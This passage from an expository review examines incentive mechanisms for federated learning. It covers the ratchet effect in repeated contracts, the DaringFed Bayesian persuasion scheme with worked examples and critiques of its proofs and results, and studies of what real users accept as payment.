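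If a low-cost client takes the small deal instead, it also makes 1.78. The server then believes that the client's cost is 2 and offers it 8 for 4 units in the second round, which earns the client 4. A low-cost client therefore does better by posing as high-cost in the first round.

To prevent this, the server has to add 4 to the payment for the large deal in the first round. Its expected gain over both rounds is then 20.67. The gain would be higher, at 21.33, if the server could commit to offering the original menu in both rounds and ignoring what it learned in the first.

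The problem gets worse with more rounds, because each later round adds 4 to the payment needed up front. With five rounds, the large deal has to pay 33.78 for 16 units. Those units cost a high-cost client 32, so that client would also take the large deal, keep the profit, and reject all later offers. The menu then no longer separates the two types.

The revelation principle, which the best one-round menu relies on, therefore fails here. *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales* (2014) credits that finding to Freixas and others in 1985 and to Laffont and Tirole in 1988. *Dynamic Pricing with Limited Commitment* (2021) shows that if a seller bases prices on a buyer's past purchases but cannot commit to future prices, the ratchet effect eliminates the whole gain from such pricing, however weakly the buyer's tastes persist from one period to the next. There are exceptions, for example when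 the goods are substitutes. The paper also points to class-action lawsuits over loyalty programmes as a sign that sellers do break their promises.

Having many clients can help. In *Turning the Ratchet* (2024), a buyer who exploits agents that have revealed their costs loses the trust of all future agents, who then reveal nothing. Fear of losing that information deters the buyer from exploiting agents. The best such contracts pay the information rent early, like the extra 4 in the example. Depending on the circumstances, agents either reveal their private information fully in the long run or never reveal it. In a federation, this deterrent works only if new clients can find out how the server treated earlier ones.

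None of the learning schemes is designed to account for the ratchet effect. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, payments fell after clients had cut their noise. They explain that the server saw the clients' high noise savings and reduced its payments, as a client worried about the ratchet effect would expect. The clients value later rounds, so they could in principle learn to hold back, but each remembers only the last payment, which leaves little room for strategy.

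Li and colleagues measure success by how close the outcome is to the one-shot equilibrium. A client that learned to disguise its cost would move the outcome away from it. In the service-oriented scheme, workers could drive the budget up by collecting little during the search. They don't try this because they are trained to maximize their earnings from each budget as if it were fixed.

Clients have more reason to hide their costs when they are few and take part repeatedly. A phone that takes part once has nothing to gain from hiding its cost, and if a server has made 50 offers at some reward, one extra refusal lowers the measured acceptance rate by only 2 percentage points. If six hospitals train together every week, the server can quickly learn each hospital's cost, and each has a lot to lose if it does.

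### When the server has a secret too

In Xin and colleagues' DaringFed scheme, the server and the clients both have private information. Only the server knows how much bandwidth it will give a client. More bandwidth saves the client time and energy, so the server can use what it knows to influence whether the client joins.

They use Bayesian persuasion, a theory Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced in 2011. A sender with private information commits in advance to a rule for what it will tell a receiver in each case. The receiver knows the rule, updates its beliefs and does what is best for itself.

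Suppose that taking part costs a client 2 if it gets a fast connection and 6 if it gets a slow one, and that both are equally likely. The reward is 3, and an update is worth 5 to the server. A client that hears nothing expects a cost of 4 and stays out. If the server always tells the truth, the client joins when the connection is fast. The server does better if it sends the message "join" whenever the connection is fast and also a third of the time when it is slow. A client that gets this message estimates a 75 percent chance of a fast connection and an expected cost of $0.75 \times 2 + 0.25 \times 6 = 3$, which the reward just covers.

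| What the server reveals | Chance that the client joins | Client's average profit | Server's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| **Everything** | 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| **"Join" by the rule above** | 67% | 0 | 1.33 |

The server's gain here comes out of the client's profit. The server must also be able to commit to the rule, because if clients suspected that it would say "join" every time, the message would give them no information and they would all stay out.

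Persuasion helps in this example only because the reward is fixed at 3. If the server could vary the reward with the message, it would do best to tell the truth, pay 2 for a fast connection and turn the client away otherwise, for an average gain of 1.5. DaringFed's formulas also use the same reward for every message.

### How DaringFed sets its messages and rewards

In each time slot, the server makes an offer to one client and updates the model as soon as that client has trained. The client judges the reward by the bandwidth that it expects after the server's message. Xin and colleagues impose three conditions on the messages:

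- A client that reacts to a message by expecting a certain bandwidth must be right on average.
- The expectations that the different messages create must average out to the prior expectation.
- Clients must be at least as likely to join as they would be if the server revealed the bandwidth.

In an equilibrium, the server cannot gain by changing either the reward or the message rule. Xin and colleagues state that exactly one equilibrium exists if the server knows the distribution of the clients' computing power. Their proof shows that a client's chance of joining rises with the bandwidth it expects, but at a decreasing rate.

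That finding weakens the case for persuasion. Suppose low and high bandwidth are equally likely, and a client joins with probability 0.3 if it knows its bandwidth is low, 0.7 if it knows it is high, and 0.6 if it expects the average. Telling clients the truth then attracts 50 percent of them on average, while telling them nothing attracts 60 percent. Whenever the chance of joining has this concave shape, no message rule attracts more clients than saying nothing. Persuasion worked in the example with fast and slow connections because all clients had the same cost and so changed their decisions at the same point.

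The server's objective also has a gap, because it doesn't require enough clients to join for the model to reach its final accuracy. It counts only the expected payments, on the grounds that this accuracy is fixed in advance, so the lowest permitted reward is always the cheapest choice.

To deal with computing power whose distribution it does not know, the server keeps a tally for each of a grid of thresholds. For each one it records how often clients joined and adds a safety margin to that frequency:

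$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2n}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of clients and $n$ is the number of times the server has used that threshold. With 1,000 clients, the margin is 0.26 after 50 tries and 0.08 after 500. The server is minimising payments, and a higher chance of joining makes a reward look more expensive, so the margin discourages the server from choosing the rewards it has tried least. In most bandit problems, such a margin has the opposite effect because it makes neglected options look attractive, so the learner tests them again.

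Xin and colleagues prove that the server's cost is within $2\xi$ of the lowest possible cost when the distribution is known, where $\xi$ is the spacing of the grid (0.01 in the simulation). The bound assumes the true chances of joining are given, so it covers only the error from rounding to the grid, not the server's losses while it is still learning those chances. One step of the proof also wrongly assumes that a higher reward makes clients no more likely to join.

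The experiments trained image models over 2,000 time slots and compared DaringFed with versions of itself that lacked one or both of its parts. FEMNIST consists of handwritten characters sorted by writer. The final accuracies, in percent, were:

| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | FEMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full scheme** | 88.4 | 69.1 | 64.4 | 34.7 |
| **Without the messages** | 87.6 | 68.7 | 57.4 | 34.3 |
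| **With a fixed reward** | 86.9 | 68.1 | 60.4 | 34.5 |
| **Without either** | 83.4 | 67.2 | 43.1 | 31.7 |

The abstract reports an improvement of 16.99 percent, which is the average relative gain over the version without either part across the four datasets. Most of it comes from FEMNIST, where the gain is almost 50 percent, compared with an average of 6 percent on the other three. The messages add seven percentage points of accuracy on FEMNIST and less than one on each of the others.

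Xin and colleagues attribute the improvement to the scheme filtering out clients with little computing power or bandwidth. On synthetic data, the server's payoff was up to 12.6 percent higher. Their experiments did not include a server that knows each client's computing power, so they do not show how much payoff the server loses by not knowing it. The scheme also rules out the ratchet effect by assuming that each client considers only its current offer, an assumption that is reasonable for phones that take part only briefly.

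### What real people accept

No published study seems to have measured what training costs real federated clients or how they respond to different rewards. The simulations described so far draw clients' costs from invented distributions, and none of these papers reports on a running system that pays its clients.

Some recent work tests mechanisms on real devices. *Mechanism Design for Federated Learning with Non-Monotonic Network Effects* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism that lets clients get a model either by taking part in training or by buying it, and uses the buyers' payments to reward those who train. On a hardware prototype, the mechanism raised the total benefit to everyone involved by up to 352 percent compared with existing ones. Researchers can use such a prototype to measure how long devices take to train, but not how much their owners would want to be paid.

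The closest evidence comes from *How Much is Performance Worth to Users?* (2022), in which researchers offered ordinary computer users a daily payment to have their computers slowed down for one or two weeks. The slowdown was real, and anyone could give up the rest of the money to get full speed back.

| Slowdown | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepted for the whole period** | 17 | 13 | 16 |
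| **Declined or dropped out** | 10 | 16 | 14 |

Each answer shows only whether that person valued avoiding the slowdown at more or less than the offer, and a server learns no more than this when a client accepts or refuses a reward. With groups of about 30, each acceptance rate is uncertain by roughly 18 percentage points either way, which is too imprecise to tell whether a bigger slowdown put more people off. Almost half of the participants (40 of 86) turned the money down or gave it up. Federated training should bother people less, because phones normally train while idle and charging.

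In the experiment behind *Collective Privacy Recovery* (2023), researchers also paid people to share data from their smartphones. Participants chose one of five levels of sharing, and the reward fell by a constant factor from each level to the next. For instance, if the lowest reward were a sixteenth of the highest, each step would halve the reward.

The researchers set the amounts after consulting their laboratory's staff, considering the budget, the task's complexity, the Swiss economy and the fact that many participants were students. They judged the rewards effective for their purpose. But they chose the amounts in advance instead of basing them on each participant's cost of sharing, and the participants shared the data itself, which clients in federated learning do not do.
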